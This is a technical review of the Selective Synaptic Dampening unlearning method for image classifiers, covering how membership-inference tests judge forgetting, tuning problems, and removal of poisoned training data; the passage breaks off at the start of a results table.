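# Limitations and Critiques of Selective Synaptic Dampening and Related Retrain-Free Unlearning

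## How Selective Synaptic Dampening works and what it promises

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), an unlearning method for neural networks that classify images. SSD finds the small share of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that matter far more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks them towards zero. It is retrain-free, meaning that it edits parameters without further training.

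Joint first authors Jack Foster and Stefan Schoepf wrote the paper as doctoral researchers working with Alexandra Brintrup, who leads the Supply Chain AI Lab at Cambridge's Institute for Manufacturing. Schoepf later co-wrote much of the follow-up work, including papers that expose limits of SSD.

### Deletion requests, bad data and the cost of starting again

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data. This is one of the most frequently exercised data rights, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) (2026, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*), and it has motivated unlearning research from the beginning (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025, *Position*). A row in a database is easy to erase, but a model trained on that row has no such record to delete, because whatever it memorised is stored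 implicitly in its parameters (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Short paper*).

The other motive for unlearning is to remove the effect of bad data. Some training examples carry wrong labels, and an attacker may have planted others to make the model misbehave (poisoned data). In a follow-up by Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024), the largest of three networks reached 86.00% accuracy when 1% of its training data contained random entry errors, and 86.77% after retraining without them. The loss is small, but the model's owner would like to recover it without a second training run.

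Exact retraining, the standard of comparison for everything that follows, means training a new model from scratch on the retain set, so the new model learns nothing from the forget set. Grasshoff and colleagues describe full retraining as very expensive, but also as the method most people consider closest to what the GDPR requires. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether anyone can demand it. Grasshoff and colleagues cite one group of legal scholars who find a basis for such a demand in the GDPR's erasure article, and guidance from the French data protection authority that a company may in principle refuse because of the cost. Retraining also requires the owner to keep the whole training set for as long as erasure requests may arrive.

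Most unlearning methods are therefore approximate, and many still fine-tune on the retain set to repair the damage from forgetting. An earlier retrain-free method, Fisher Forgetting, added noise to every parameter. When Foster and colleagues used it to forget one image class, the network's accuracy on everything else fell to 1.18%. SSD differs mainly in that it leaves most parameters unchanged.

### Measuring importance

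SSD assumes that some parameters are important to the forget set but not to the retain set. Foster and colleagues infer this from evidence that deep networks memorise individual training examples and that parameters in later layers specialise in particular features. As an illustration, they say that a network that can identify the person in a picture threatens privacy, while one that can only tell that the picture shows a person does not.

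To find the specialised parameters, SSD gives each parameter an importance score, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. In practice the score for parameter $\theta_i$ on a dataset of $N$ examples is

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y_n$ of input $x_n$. A large score means that a nudge to the parameter would noticeably move those probabilities. What one would ideally measure is the curvature of the loss, that is, how steeply the network's error rises when a parameter moves away from its trained value. Curvature requires second derivatives, which are expensive. The Fisher diagonal stands in for it using only the first derivatives that ordinary training computes anyway. The match is exact only under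 idealised conditions (the labels would have to follow the network's own predicted probabilities), and the diagonal ignores pairs of parameters that matter jointly.

SSD computes these scores over all the training data, giving $I_{D,i}$, and then over only the forget set, giving $I_{f,i}$. The owner can compute $I_{D,i}$ once, store the scores and discard the data.

### From pruning to dampening

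Foster and colleagues develop their rule from a cruder one that sets to zero every parameter with any importance to the forget set. This would certainly cause forgetting, but it would also wreck the network, because most parameters have some importance to almost any data. They first add a threshold, alpha, and prune a parameter only if it is more than alpha times as important to the forget set as to the data that should stay.

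They reject thresholded pruning too, because it treats a parameter barely over the line exactly like one that is vastly more important to the forget set. To protect the retain set under such a rule, one has to set alpha high, and a high alpha spares too many of the parameters that hold the unwanted data. So the final version shrinks each selected parameter according to how specialised it is:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } I_{f,i} > \alpha\, I_{D,i} \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, I_{D,i}}{I_{f,i}},\, 1\right)$$

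A smaller lambda shrinks the selected parameters more. The cap at 1 stops a large lambda from making them grow.

The formula compares importance on the forget set with importance on all the training data, although the retain set would be the more natural choice. Using the full training data is faster because its importance scores need computing only once, whereas those for the retain set change with every deletion request. Foster and colleagues argue that the substitution makes little difference because the forget set is normally a tiny part of the training data, so the scores for the full data and the retain set are nearly identical.

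For most parameters that is right, but it is least true of the specialised parameters that SSD is looking for. Suppose the forget set makes up a share $p$ of the training data. If the scores are averages over single examples, as in the formula above, then $I_D = p\,I_f + (1-p)\,I_r$, where $I_r$ is importance on the retain set, and the selection rule becomes

$$I_f > \frac{\alpha(1-p)}{1-\alpha p}\, I_r$$

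as long as $\alpha p$ is below 1. With alpha at 10 and a forget set of 1% of the data, a parameter must be 11 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set, which is close to the intended 10. At 5% the figure is 19. At 10% or more, no parameter can qualify. (Code that squares the gradients of whole batches will depart from these numbers somewhat.) Foster and colleagues themselves note that unlearning experiments typically forget no more than 5 to 10% of the data, and leave larger forget sets to future work.

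### A worked example, and how close the rule comes to pruning

Suppose alpha = 10, lambda = 1, and three parameters each have the value 0.30. The first is 50 times as important to the forget set as to all the training data. This ratio is above the threshold of 10, so SSD multiplies the parameter by 1/50, which reduces it to 0.006. The second has a ratio of 12, so SSD multiplies it by 1/12, which reduces it to 0.025. The third has a ratio of 8, which is below the threshold, so it stays at 0.30.

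The formula makes the gap between the second and third parameters much wider than the gap between the first and second. Every selected parameter has a ratio above alpha, and its multiplier is lambda divided by that ratio, so the multiplier is always below lambda/alpha (provided lambda is no larger than alpha, as in all the published settings). With alpha = 10 and lambda = 1, a selected parameter loses more than 90% of its value, while one just under the threshold loses nothing.

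Foster and colleagues tested two networks: ResNet18, which has 11 million parameters, and a Vision Transformer with 85 million. Their data came from CIFAR, a collection of small photographs sorted into classes, and from a set of celebrity faces. Their settings imply these limits:

| Network and task | alpha | lambda | A selected parameter keeps less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, all CIFAR tasks | 10 | 1 | 10% of its value |
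| Vision Transformer, whole CIFAR class | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Vision Transformer, part of a CIFAR class | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| ResNet18, one person's face | 50 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

The graded rule is effectively pruning in the face task and close to it in the others. Avoiding a jump at the threshold would require lambda to equal alpha, and the paper's automated search for good settings tried lambda only up to 5. None of the paper's result tables compares dampening with plain pruning at the same alpha, so it remains unclear how much the grading contributes, though the threshold probably accounts for most of the effect.

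### The headline result

The experiment that best shows SSD's promise removes "rocket", one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, from a trained ResNet18. Before unlearning, the network classified 80.90% of rockets correctly and 76.27% of the images in the other classes. After SSD, it classified no rockets correctly, and its accuracy on the other classes was 74.54%. A network retrained without the rocket images scored 0% and 72.83%. On a Vision Transformer, SSD also reduced accuracy on rockets to zero, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed, from 88.88% to 88.90%. Foster and colleagues report that forgetting this class changed only 1.7% of the parameters, but they don't say which of the two networks this figure describes.

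These numbers are good, but "rocket" was one of only two classes used to search for values of alpha and lambda, so the results show how SSD performs on a class it was tuned for. Zero accuracy also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a network can stop giving an answer and still hold the information needed to give it. A membership inference attack (MIA) was used to test for this, by guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. SSD came close to the retrained network on this test too.

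Zero accuracy on the forgotten images is the right target only when a whole class is removed. Foster and colleagues also tested removing part of a class and removing random images from all classes. In CIFAR-20, which sorts the same photographs into 20 broader groups, a ResNet18 retrained without any pictures of the sea still put 91.47% of them in the correct group, because it had learned from similar scenes. A method that drove this figure to zero would over-forget, removing abilities that an exactly retrained model has. Across all their tasks, Foster and colleagues found that SSD was on average the closest to retraining of the methods they compared. They added that it was hard to name a best method because the field had no agreed way of scoring such comparisons.

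### Doing without labels, and without the training data

The Fisher score needs the correct label of every example, and labels may be missing. A company might want to remove a catalogue of copyrighted pictures from a model without knowing how they were labelled or whether they were in the training data. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaces the Fisher score with the average size of the gradient of $\|f(x;\theta)\|^2$, the squared length of the network's output vector. This measures how far the output as a whole would move if the parameter changed, without using labels. The selection and dampening rules stay the same. On the rocket task with ResNet18, this variant also reduced accuracy on the class to zero and kept 75.67% accuracy on the rest, slightly more than SSD. It still needs one pass over the full training data.

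Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, dropped that requirement as well. Their zero-shot method, on which Schoepf also worked, needs only the trained model and the forget set. It makes noisy copies of each example to be forgotten and adjusts the network to reduce

$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(x+\xi)\|}{\|\xi\|}$$

averaged over the copies, where $\xi$ is the random noise. This flattens the network's output around the example. The reasoning is that a network can infer a typical example from its neighbours, so its output there is already flat and hardly changes. An unusual example that the network had to memorise tends to lie where the output changes sharply, often near the boundary between two classes, and smoothing moves that boundary. The adjustment is one round of gradient steps over the forget set, so this method is not retrain-free in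 the strict sense. Its results were less even than SSD's. On the rocket class a Vision Transformer still classified 51.9% of rockets correctly afterwards, where a retrained one scored zero.

### No guarantee

The first limitation of SSD that Foster and colleagues list is that it is not certified, meaning no mathematical result guarantees that it has removed any given example. They say the same of every method they compared it with. The zero-shot paper acknowledges the same limitation and warns that an organisation might believe it had removed a person's data when it had not.

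A certified method comes with a bound on how far its result can differ from exact retraining. Training involves chance, so the bound compares probabilities. Let $X$ be the model after unlearning and $Y$ the model after exact retraining. In the definition given in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), a method achieves $(\epsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

$$e^{-\epsilon}\left(\Pr[Y \in T] - \delta\right) \le \Pr[X \in T] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[Y \in T] + \delta$$

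When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two distributions are the same and the unlearning is exact. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, an outcome that has a 1% chance under retraining has at most about a 2.7% chance after unlearning. An outcome is anything that someone could compute from the finished model, including the result of a membership inference attack, so the bound applies to every such test, including those not yet devised.

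Such guarantees are easiest to prove for simple models whose loss has a single valley, unlike that of deep networks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several recent attempts to extend them to deep networks, most of which combine noise with specially adapted training steps. The procedure in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) clips and adds noise until it meets the two chosen values above, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and then fine-tunes on the retain set to recover accuracy. One of the networks in that paper had about 4,000 parameters. The fine-tuning requires stored training data and further training, both of which SSD was designed to avoid.

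## Whether membership-inference tests show that data has been forgotten

SSD has no certificate, and accuracy alone can't show forgetting, so the claim that it removes data rests above all on membership inference attacks.

### What the attack measures

Foster and colleagues took their attack from *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (2023) by Vikram Chundawat and colleagues. The tester trains a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to distinguish the network's outputs on training images from its outputs on images outside the training data. The tester then applies the classifier to the network's outputs on the forget set. The attack score is the percentage of the forget set that the classifier labels as training data.

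A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so SSD's membership-inference score of 2.20% on "rocket" with ResNet18 means that the test classified 11 of them as training data, down from 467 before unlearning.

The rule can also miss training data. In the face task it picked out only 34.38% of the forget set before any unlearning, although the network had trained on all of those photographs. A low score can therefore mean that the attack is weak.

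### Why zero is the wrong target

Foster and colleagues argue that the score after unlearning should match a retrained model's score, rather than be as low as possible. Their reason, which they credit to Chundawat and colleagues, is the "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In their example, a network recognises other aircraft but classifies a Boeing as a mushroom. No ordinary network would make that mistake, so an attacker who sees it can guess that someone tried to remove the Boeing.

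This is a sensible criterion, but it compares only two averages. An attack could flag half of the forget set as training data for each of two networks, but a different half for each. Foster and colleagues also concede that the field has no standard evaluation and no agreement on what a good attack score is.

### Whole classes

SSD comes closest to matching a retrained network's membership-inference score when it removes a whole class. Foster and colleagues report 20 such results on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, and in 18 of them the score after SSD is within 9 percentage points of the retrained network's. The original networks scored between 75% and 96% on the same classes, so SSD removed most of the difference between the original and retrained networks.

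An independent comparison by Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (December 2024), *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification*, supports this. They used five unlearning methods to remove the "rocket" class from a ResNet18. SSD scored 0.8% against 1.4% for retraining, the closest match of the five, and ran about 27 times as fast as retraining. They called SSD balanced and efficient. On a Vision Transformer, SSD scored 3.0% against 1.2% for retraining, and two other methods came closer to the retrained score. However, "rocket" is the only image class they removed, and SSD's inventors had tuned its settings on that class.

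The attack score can also be low when the network still recognizes much of the class it was meant to forget. After SSD was applied to a Vision Transformer to forget the electrical devices class in CIFAR-20 ("ED" in the tables), the attack score on that class fell from 91.60% to 1.32%, or 33 of 2,500 images. Retraining gave 9.82%, so SSD looks successful whether the goal is a low score or one close to the retrained network's. Yet the network still classified 53.53% of the electrical devices correctly, while the retrained network classified none correctly. Similarly, for the "lamp" class in CIFAR-100, the attack score was 0.40% but accuracy was still 36.89%.

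*Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* repeats both results and highlights them as failures of SSD. The adaptive version, which sets alpha automatically, reduced accuracy on both classes to zero, but its attack scores were higher than SSD's, at 5.72% for electrical devices and 1.4% for lamps. Ranking the two versions by lowest attack score would therefore favor SSD, even though it left much of each class in place.

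This is probably because the attack depends on the pattern of the outputs, not on whether the answer is right. Dampening may have lowered the network's confidence on electrical devices so much that its outputs no longer resembled those for training data, even though the correct class still ranked first about half the time.

### Parts of classes

Removing only part of a class is a harder test, because the score to match may be far from zero. The CIFAR-20 results for pictures of the sea and of babies, all in percent, show how SSD copes:

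| Pictures removed | Network | Attack score, original | Attack score, retrained | Attack score, SSD | Accuracy, retrained | Accuracy, SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | ResNet18 | 90.80 | 52.09 | 21.80 | 91.47 | 75.35 |
| Sea | Vision Transformer | 88.40 | 65.96 | 82.20 | 95.12 | 97.05 |
| Baby | ResNet18 | 90.40 | 44.82 | 1.40 | 80.03 | 8.85 |
| Baby | Vision Transformer | 91.60 | 77.37 | 77.20 | 93.23 | 94.10 |

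SSD matches retraining well when the retrained score is close to zero, but much less reliably when it is higher. For three of the classes in this test (lamps, mushrooms and rockets), the retrained scores are all below 6%, and SSD comes within 7 points of them on both networks. On "sea", SSD over-forgets with ResNet18, lowering the score by 69 points where retraining lowered it by 39. With the Vision Transformer it lowers the score too little, by 6 points where retraining lowered it by 22. On "baby", SSD matches retraining almost perfectly on one network and shows the largest gap of the test on the other.

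Foster and colleagues present "sea" as a case where two rival methods push the membership-inference score close to zero, which may cause the Streisand effect, while SSD stays closer to retraining. That is fair, but fine-tuning the original network on the retain set gave scores of 62.82% on ResNet18 and 65.04% on the Vision Transformer, closer to retraining than SSD on both. However, it lowered accuracy on everything else by 8 to 10 points.

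The follow-up paper, *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, applies the criterion inconsistently. It repeats the warning about scores far below a retrained model's, but then describes the adaptive version's result on "sea" as stronger unlearning. On the Vision Transformer, the adaptive version scored 38.20%, 28 points below retraining, while SSD scored 16 points above retraining. On ResNet18, the adaptive version scored 2.60% and the retrained model 52.09%. By the criterion both papers adopt, the adaptive version did worse than SSD on both networks.

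It is hard to say how much of this is chance. SSD is deterministic, meaning that the same original network always gives the same result, so Foster and colleagues report its results on whole classes and parts of classes in CIFAR without any spread. But training the original network involves chance, and they used only one per task. Accuracy also varied between their retraining runs. For the Vision Transformer on the rocket pictures in CIFAR-20, it was 22.26% ± 8.34 points. SSD might have done noticeably better or worse on "sea" with a different original network.

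### Random examples

A person's deletion request will rarely cover a whole class, so removing randomly chosen examples is a more realistic test. In this setting, the attack barely distinguishes networks that trained on the removed examples from networks that didn't. Foster and colleagues removed 100 random images from CIFAR-10. On ResNet18, the attack score was 75.78% for the original network, 74.22% after retraining and 72.65% after SSD. The original network, which had trained on all of these images, was about as close to the retrained one as the SSD network was. On the Vision Transformer, the corresponding scores were 90.76%, 91.77% and 85.54%. There the original network was closer to the retrained one than the SSD network was, and the retrained network scored slightly higher than the original despite never having trained on the images.

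The differences on ResNet18 are also too small to mean much. A share of about 75%, measured on 100 images, varies by about 4 points through sampling alone. (The paper prints a spread of 0.04 beside these scores, which appears to be a fraction, meaning 4 points. The follow-up paper prints 4.17 for the adaptive version on the same test.)

Safa and colleagues ran a larger version, removing between 5% and 45% of CIFAR-10 from ResNet18. At every size, SSD's attack score matched the original network's to four decimal places. They suggest that the importance scores for the two sets of data were too similar. This is consistent with the selection rule's limit on the size of the forget set, which is about a fifteenth of the data at their alpha of 15. SSD seems to have had no meaningful effect on the network, yet its score at 5% was 76.92%, close enough to the 74.84% for retraining to be taken for a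 good match.

Safa and colleagues also conclude that on the Vision Transformer both SSD and retraining failed to unlearn. But the retrained network never saw the images it was supposed to forget, so in its case the fault is in the measure. Overall, they recommend Incompetent Teacher, a method by Chundawat and colleagues that trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set. They say that the best score is one close to the retrained network's, but Incompetent Teacher scored 44.68% in the 5% test, about 30 points below retraining.

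The text experiments, on Arabic hotel reviews, are harder to draw conclusions from. A network retrained without the one-star reviews still had 66% of its original accuracy on them, which shouldn't be possible if that rating was missing from its training data.

Membership-inference attacks are less able to identify a network's training images when the network classifies new images well, which makes traces of single images hard to detect on CIFAR-10. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well attacks could tell removed examples from retained ones after exact retraining. It used the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 50%. The best attack reached about 91% on CIFAR-100, where the networks classified 72% of test images correctly, but only 67% on CIFAR-10, where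 they classified 94% correctly.

### Attacks calibrated for each example

Some of the weakness comes from the attack applying one rule to every image. Suppose that any competent network is 99% confident about a clear photograph of an aeroplane, whether or not it trained on it. For an odd picture, such as an aeroplane half hidden by cloud, networks that trained on it are 90% confident and networks that didn't are 20% confident. If an unlearning method only partly works, confidence in the odd picture might fall to 70%. A rule that treats confidence above 95% as a sign of training will flag the clear photograph whether or not the network trained on it, and will pass the odd picture as forgotten. A tester who knows that 20% is normal for the odd picture without training on it will see that 70% is suspicious.

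To learn what is normal, the tester trains many stand-in networks, called shadow models, some with the example and some without it. For an example $z$ on which the audited network gives output $s$, the attack then computes a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{p(s \mid z \text{ was trained on and then unlearned})}{p(s \mid z \text{ was never trained on})}$$

A large ratio is evidence that the network was once trained on $z$. The tester estimates both probabilities for $z$ alone, so results for ordinary pictures no longer obscure the result for an unusual one.

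Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to unlearning with an attack called U-LiRA, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, describe U-LiRA as the first attack to evaluate unlearning one example at a time, and report that it found existing methods more vulnerable than earlier tests had.

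Naderloui and colleagues then built a stronger attack, RULI, and aimed it at examples that networks memorise heavily. They did not test SSD. For four other unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, they counted how many forgotten examples an attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the examples the network had never trained on. By this measure, RULI identified about 12 times as many as an attack that applied one rule to every example. The results also depended on which examples were chosen. Against the unlearning method Scrub, U-LiRA identified 1.13% of random examples from one class, but 8.6% of heavily memorised examples mixed with easier ones.

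RULI also separates two things that the SSD papers measure with one number: whether an attacker can tell that an example was once in the training data, and whether the network behaves like a retrained one. When a method pruned small weights and then fine-tuned, RULI identified only 1.4% of the memorised examples as former training data. At the same false-positive rate, it could distinguish the network's behaviour from a retrained network's on 23.3% of them. SSD's criterion is similarity to a retrained network, which an average attack score measures poorly.

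They excluded whole-class removal, SSD's best case, from their own tests because it breaks the assumptions behind membership attacks. If all the rocket images have been removed, for example, an attacker can identify them by their label without querying the network.

Wang and colleagues included SSD among seven approximate methods in an audit of class removal, which they note is usually considered easier than removing random examples. Their attack, IAM, needs only one shadow model. It places the model's response to each example on a scale between the responses of a network not trained on that example and the original network, so it can detect partial forgetting. They report that approximate methods in general risk both incomplete removal and damage to retained data. They also found that an attack can be good at detecting whether an example was in the training data but poor at measuring its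 degree of membership. On CIFAR-10, the scores of one well-regarded attack, RMIA, fell as the true degree of membership rose.

### When a failed attack means something else

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to the whole approach. An attacker learns to separate training data from unseen data, and the auditor then applies the result to unlearned data, which may resemble neither. Their bound on the attack's error contains the term

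$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_\infty(F_t \,\|\, F_u)}$$

where $F_t$ is the distribution of the data that the attack learned from, $F_u$ is that of the unlearned data, and $D_\infty$ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. Giving the attack more examples to learn from doesn't shrink this term. They conclude that the bias is unavoidable, which goes too far, since an upper bound limits how wrong an attack can be without proving that it is wrong. But their experiments show how much depends on the choice of attack. On ResNet18 networks retrained without 5% of CIFAR-10, where forgetting was complete by construction, different attacks judged between 39% and 89% of the removed examples to be unseen.

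Their alternative estimates what share of the unlearned examples look unseen in the network's internal features. They tested SSD's predecessor, Fisher Forgetting, but not SSD itself. Fisher Forgetting came last, scoring 32.51% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, against 89.84% for retraining. That result doesn't apply to SSD, which leaves most parameters unchanged. The estimate also assumes that unlearned examples are a blend of seen and unseen ones, which is hard to reconcile with their own argument that such examples differ from both.

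The clearest example of an attack failing after SSD without showing that data was forgotten comes from face data. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SSD to remove five people from a network that sorts family-album photographs by age group. The attack's AUC was then 0.54, close to guessing and the second-best result in its comparison group. But the attack failed because SSD had badly damaged the network, whose mean average precision (where 100 is perfect) on the people it was meant to keep fell to 13.7, compared with 90.3 after retraining.

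The AUC was 0.21 when five people were removed from a larger set of celebrity photographs. This is far below guessing, so an attacker could do well by reversing every answer. The score on retained people was again very low, at 22.6. SSD did much better when 20 people were removed from a high-resolution celebrity set, with an AUC of 0.51 and a score on retained people of 68.0, against 70.7 for retraining. The collapses may be partly due to the setting, because Fan and colleagues grouped SSD with methods that work from limited data about the people to forget, whereas its inventors assumed access to the complete forget set.

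## Whether unwanted data sits in a few parameters that can be found

SSD ruined two of the three face networks that Fan and colleagues tested, so it must have shrunk parameters that those networks needed to recognise everyone else. SSD can avoid such damage only if the network stores what it memorised about particular examples in a small share of its parameters, importance scores can identify those parameters, and a single threshold (alpha) can separate them from the parameters that hold shared knowledge. Most of the direct evidence concerns the threshold, and much of it comes from SSD's inventors.

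### One threshold for every task

Foster and colleagues tuned alpha and lambda only on rockets and one of CIFAR-20's vehicle groups. They concede that finding suitable values is a practical limitation, but point out that the values they used stayed within a factor of ten across two very different networks.

A factor of ten can exceed the entire usable range of alpha. The follow-up paper, *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, reports that alpha works between about 10 and 80 when a ResNet18 has to forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100. Below 10, accuracy on the other classes suffers. Above 80, SSD changes too little and the membership-inference score starts to climb. In CIFAR-20, where the same rocket pictures are part of a broader vehicle class, the range is only 5 to 25. The images are identical, so the right alpha must depend on what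 else the network has learned.

SSD's standard alpha for ResNet18 is 10, at the bottom of the usable range for one of the classes used to tune it, so a small shift can put it outside that range. When SSD removed the "baby" class from CIFAR-100 at this setting, accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.38% to 44.05%, while a retrained network reached 73.10%. Both measures of forgetting looked fine, as the network classified no babies correctly and the attack score was 5.40%, against 2.44% for retraining. On a Vision Transformer, with alpha at 5, forgetting the same class lowered accuracy on the other classes by about a third of a percentage point.

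Lambda seems to matter much less. The follow-up paper found that it made little difference except at zero, where accuracy fell sharply. Setting lambda to zero turns SSD into plain pruning, so this is some evidence that dampening works better than pruning. But the result comes from a search on the rocket class alone, and it is puzzling. With alpha at 10, a lambda of 0.1 would already shrink every selected parameter by more than 99%, which should have almost the same effect as pruning.

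In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning at Scale via Lipschitz Regularization* (another title of the zero-shot paper described earlier), Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) tested SSD without tuning it for each class. They searched for settings on one class and used them for all the others, reasoning that nobody knows in advance what a model will have to forget. This worked well on the Vision Transformer, where removing any one of five classes changed accuracy on the rest of CIFAR-100 by less than a point. It did not work well on VGG11, an older type of image network. Removing "lamp" lowered accuracy on the other classes by little more than one point, but removing "sea" lowered it from 66.65% to 32.75%.

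The face results on VGG11 were worse. Before unlearning, the network recognised about 94% of the photographs of other people. Afterwards it recognised between 0.82% and 85.96%, depending on which of five people SSD had removed. The lowest figure is about the same as guessing at random among 105 celebrities. With the settings SSD's inventors chose for faces, a ResNet18 had forgotten the same five people and kept an average accuracy of 98.42%. So SSD can do this task, but someone has to find the right setting for the network.

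The owner can easily detect a collapse on this scale with some test images, then go back to the original network and try a higher alpha. Forgetting too little is harder to detect, because the owner has no retrained network to compare with. Foster and colleagues, whose result tables cover only single requests, also warn that without a repair step SSD can handle only a finite number of requests before accuracy on the remaining data declines, and that badly chosen settings make this worse.

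### Setting alpha automatically

The follow-up paper's adaptive version fixes lambda at 1 and sets alpha from the size of the forget set. In the notation used earlier, with $|D_f|$ and $|D|$ for the number of examples in the forget set and in all the training data, the rule is

$$\alpha = P_q\!\left(\frac{I_{f,i}}{I_{D,i}}\right), \qquad q = 100 - \log\!\left(1 + 100\,\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}\right)$$

where $P_q$ is the $q$-th percentile over all parameters. In effect, the rule decides what share of the parameters to change, and picks those with the highest ratios. The logarithm makes this share grow more slowly than the forget set, on the assumption that similar images share some of the parameters that memorise them.

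The paper prints the ratio inverted, with $I_D$ in the numerator. This must be a mistake, because the percentile would then no longer select the parameters most specialised to the forget set. The paper also doesn't give the base of the logarithm, which affects how many parameters the rule changes. For a forget set of 1% of the data, the rule changes 0.69% of the parameters with a natural logarithm and 0.30% with base 10.

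The adaptive version fixes the "baby" failure on ResNet18, keeping 76.10% accuracy on the other classes. But its quota depends on the amount of data to forget, not its content. When baby pictures were only part of a CIFAR-20 class, SSD left a Vision Transformer's accuracy on them close to that of a retrained model, while the adaptive version over-forgot, cutting it to 40.71%.

The adaptive version of SSD also selects parameters by percentile, so it shrinks its full quota even if no parameter is specialised. Ordinary SSD changes nothing when the forget set is too large for any parameter to qualify.

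This may help explain its results on data entry errors. The test used small networks that predict whether an online order will arrive early, on time or late. Between 0.25% and 10% of the training examples were randomly mislabelled, in 100 different ways for each error rate. With 2.5% errors, unlearning raised the largest network's test accuracy from 86.18% to 87.10%. With 7.5% errors, it lowered that network's accuracy by about one percentage point, and with 10%, it lowered it from 86.56% to 82.53%. The two smaller networks' accuracy barely changed at 10%.

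The paper attributes this result to the number of changes needed and the lack of a repair step. It also reasonably advises that such a high error rate probably points to a problem in data collection, which the owner should fix instead. But the errors did little harm, since retraining without the erroneous 10% reached only 86.73% accuracy. The largest network's accuracy before unlearning even rose slightly as the error rate increased, so gains of under a point are weak evidence that the method removed the errors.

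### What the importance scores find

SSD's importance scores did well in a test where retraining failed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) considered an owner who has found only some of the bad data, a share called the discovery rate. They put a small patch of white pixels in the corner of 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and labelled all 500 as the same class. A network trained on this data learns to assign any image with the patch, called a trigger, to that class.

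Retraining without the identified images didn't help until the discovery rate reached 80%, because the network relearned the trigger from the poisoned images still in the data. SSD restored the correct predictions at a discovery rate of 10%, with only 50 of the images known. It also worked at low discovery rates on medical scans of lymph nodes. SSD has an advantage because it doesn't train on the contaminated data, and the undiscovered poisoned images have little effect on an average over the whole training set.

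This is good evidence that a few parameters carry the trigger and that the scores can be used to find them, but SSD also dampened other parameters. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100.

In their other test, Goel and colleagues labelled half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. SSD did not improve on the original network. They suggest that a trigger depends on a few parameters, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. As evidence, they report that a few parameters had importance ratios as high as 800 for the trigger, whereas none reached 200 for the swapped classes.

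That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the swapped images made up 10% of CIFAR-10 and the poisoned ones 1%. Under SSD's rule, a larger forget set lowers the highest ratio any parameter can reach, wherever the network stores the information. But SSD also failed on swapped classes in CIFAR-100, where both kinds of bad data made up 1%, so forget-set size can't be the whole explanation.

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) suggests that the damage SSD does when it removes a trigger comes from the ratio of a parameter's importance for the forget set to its importance for all the training data. If these values are 2 and 1, the ratio is 2, and SSD leaves the parameter alone. If a poor estimate puts the second value at 0.05, the ratio becomes 40, and SSD shrinks the parameter almost to zero even though the network needs it. Very small importance values are common, so even small errors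 in them can make SSD select the wrong parameters.

Their remedy is the loss-free version of SSD with the plain length of the network's output in place of the squared length:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \|f(x_k;\theta)\|}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The gradient of the squared length is the gradient of the length multiplied by $2\|f(x_k;\theta)\|$, which gives more weight to examples with large outputs. Dropping the square removes this extra weight, and Schoepf and colleagues report that it makes extreme values rarer.

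They also found a fault in how Goel and colleagues had tuned SSD. The tuning favored settings that changed the network's prediction on as many of the known poisoned images as possible. But about a tenth of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images already belonged to the trigger's target class, so their labels were correct, and the only way to change those predictions is to damage the network. Potion instead lowers alpha step by step and stops once the network gives the poisoned label to few enough of the known poisoned images.

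The results below are averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 0.2% to 2% of the data poisoned and discovery rates from 10% to 100%. Healing means the network gives the correct answer for a picture with the trigger, not merely that it stops giving the attacker's answer.

| Method | Search for alpha | Poison healed (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
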